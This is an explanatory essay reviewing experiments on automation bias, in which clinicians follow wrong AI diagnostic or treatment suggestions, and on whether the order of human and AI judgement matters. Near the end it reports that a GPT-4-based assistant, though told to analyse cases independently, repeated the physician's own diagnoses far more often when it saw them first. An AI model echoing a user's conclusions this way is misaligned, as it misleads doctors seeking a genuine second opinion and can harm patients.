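In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail, first without help and then with predictions from a program. When the researchers systematically biased the predictions, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level. Explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce the loss. Some of these clinicians evidently knew enough to diagnose such patients correctly but went wrong after seeing the program's answer.

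Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
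|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners. Knowledge made a similar difference among Mamede's residents. Part of the gap between the two columns may exist because right suggestions helped, not only because wrong ones misled. The figures can't separate these effects because they don't include mammograms read without a suggestion.

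Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, thinks experts check a program's explanation against what they already know. Someone with less experience may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

Doctors in practice may be harder to mislead than these experiments suggest. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and apparently rejected it in the rest. Even so, 10% of the errors led to unnecessary drug treatment.

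### Experts who gave up a correct answer

A more direct measure of automation bias is how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a working AI program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

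Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. Of the 560 estimates made with the program's help, 67 moved across that line to agree with the program. In 29 of these the expert corrected a mistake, and in 38 the expert replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are 7% of the 560 estimates, which the researchers report as the rate of automation bias.

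This figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the program was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the error was possible. But some of the 38 changes would probably have happened anyway, because people seldom estimate the same image identically twice, and near the line a small difference changes the result. The experts never repeated the task without the program, so we can't tell how many changes were due to chance.

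The experts' estimates were also closer to the truth with the program's help. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to measure how much the program influenced the experts' final estimates. The experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had a weight of 0.44, which the researchers describe as moderate anchoring.

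But averaging two imperfect estimates is often sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is rational to give good independent advice about half the weight. An expert who first said 20% and then saw 40% might settle on 30%. That crosses the line, but it doesn't mean the program's figure kept the expert from considering anything else. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the program's influence, because if the program and a fresh look at the image both tend towards the truth, they will partly agree even when the expert ignores the program.

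Experts gave the program more weight under time pressure (0.48 compared with 0.41), and those with more experience relied on the program less. When experts gave up a correct answer, their new estimate was further from the truth if they had been under time pressure.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the program

Doctors who follow wrong advice might still learn from their patients' outcomes that it was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the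 doctors rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
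| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the AI's labels look correct. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and treated patients recovered more often. At these rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" group would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who looked only at each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI was right.

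This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whether or not they were treated. The physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they saw little of what happened without the drug. But they left about 19 of the others untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison, and they still rated the useless drug at 47.

The labels were about treatment rather than diagnosis, and the physicians had no information about the disease except what supposedly came from the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an official classification may be reasonable in those circumstances, but they still think the recoveries should have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug.

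Two other results suggest that trust in AI was not the whole explanation. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than other physicians. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public, without explicitly presenting the labels as coming from an AI. An expectation from any source may affect how people choose and interpret evidence. But the two studies tested different kinds of people, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a trial that varies the source of the labels.

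### Who should give a diagnosis first?

If a program's suggestion can stop doctors from thinking of other diagnoses, they might do better to make their own diagnosis before seeing it. Kostopoulou's 2014 trial doesn't support this, since the early list did at least as well as the late one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of the language model GPT-4 that they had instructed to work with a physician.

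Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers, showed them to the model and then revised them. The model could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician alone (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
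| Model first, then the physician | 85% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

This doesn't show that it is safe for the model to go first. The model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so a physician who copied its answers would have done well. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the order might matter most when the model is wrong. They suspect that the model's conclusions are more persuasive when physicians see them first, and they cite radiology research that found such an effect. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next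 steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis but fell in 12.

The physician can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently, even when it had already seen the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A doctor who mentions kidney stones before asking the model for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

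A better arrangement might be for the program to analyse the case without seeing the doctor's diagnosis, show the doctor a long list of possibilities at the start, and reveal its top-ranked diagnosis only after the doctor had chosen one. This would keep the benefit of Kostopoulou's early list while leaving the two diagnoses independent, but none of these trials tested it.

### Deference or a blocked idea?

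Suppose a program displays "kidney stone" next to the record of the man with pain in his left side. One doctor notices his low blood pressure and thinks of a leaking aorta, but dismisses the idea because the program is usually right. Another doctor also knows how a leaking aorta presents but never thinks of it, because the suggestion has turned their attention to stones. The first doctor deferred to the program, and only the second shows the Einstellung effect. Because both make the same wrong diagnosis, researchers can't distinguish the two errors in a trial that only counts wrong answers.

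The two doctors need different remedies. The first would benefit from knowing when the program tends to be wrong. That warning might do little for the second, who isn't aware of having ruled anything out. The second might do better to see the program's suggestion later.

To separate the effect of a suggestion from the effect of its source, researchers have to keep the suggestion the same and change the source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this with 372 Danish family physicians in *AI adoption by human experts*. The physicians estimated the likelihood that patients had a bacterial urinary infection, then received a further result and estimated again. The researchers told some physicians that the result came from an AI tool and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. They also told the physicians how accurate the result was, which was the same for both sources.

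The physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI than when it came from the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI's result, so they were not deferring to it. They also interpreted it less skillfully. A positive dipstick typically doubles the odds of an infection, roughly, while a negative one cuts them to about a third, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. They seem to have learned from experience how to read the familiar test, which fits the view that errors come from missing knowledge.

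Doctors may defer more to software when they have little else to rely on. Huang's physicians knew the disease well and had already formed an opinion from the symptoms, whereas those in the Vinas experiments were dealing with a fictional disease. But Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a wrong suggestion stops doctors from thinking of the right diagnosis. Testing this would require a trial with a misleading diagnosis and at least four randomly assigned groups.

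| What doctors see before the case | Expected result if they defer to the machine | Expected result if the idea blocks others |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| A wrong diagnosis from a program they trust | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| The same diagnosis from a program they know is no better than guessing | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| The same diagnosis, credited to no one | Mostly right | Often wrong |

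The researchers could ask doctors in the last group to rate how likely a kidney stone is before they read the rest of the case, without saying that anyone had suggested the diagnosis. Hannah and Brooks biased their participants in much the same way.

Both the suggested diagnosis and its source would probably affect the results. Suppose that 80% of doctors are right without a suggestion, 50% with the trusted program and 65% with the uncredited diagnosis. Half of the 30-point loss would come from the suggested diagnosis and half from its source. The researchers could also ask the doctors to list every disease they had considered before choosing. The leaking aorta should be on the list if a doctor deferred to the program, but not if the doctor's thinking was blocked.
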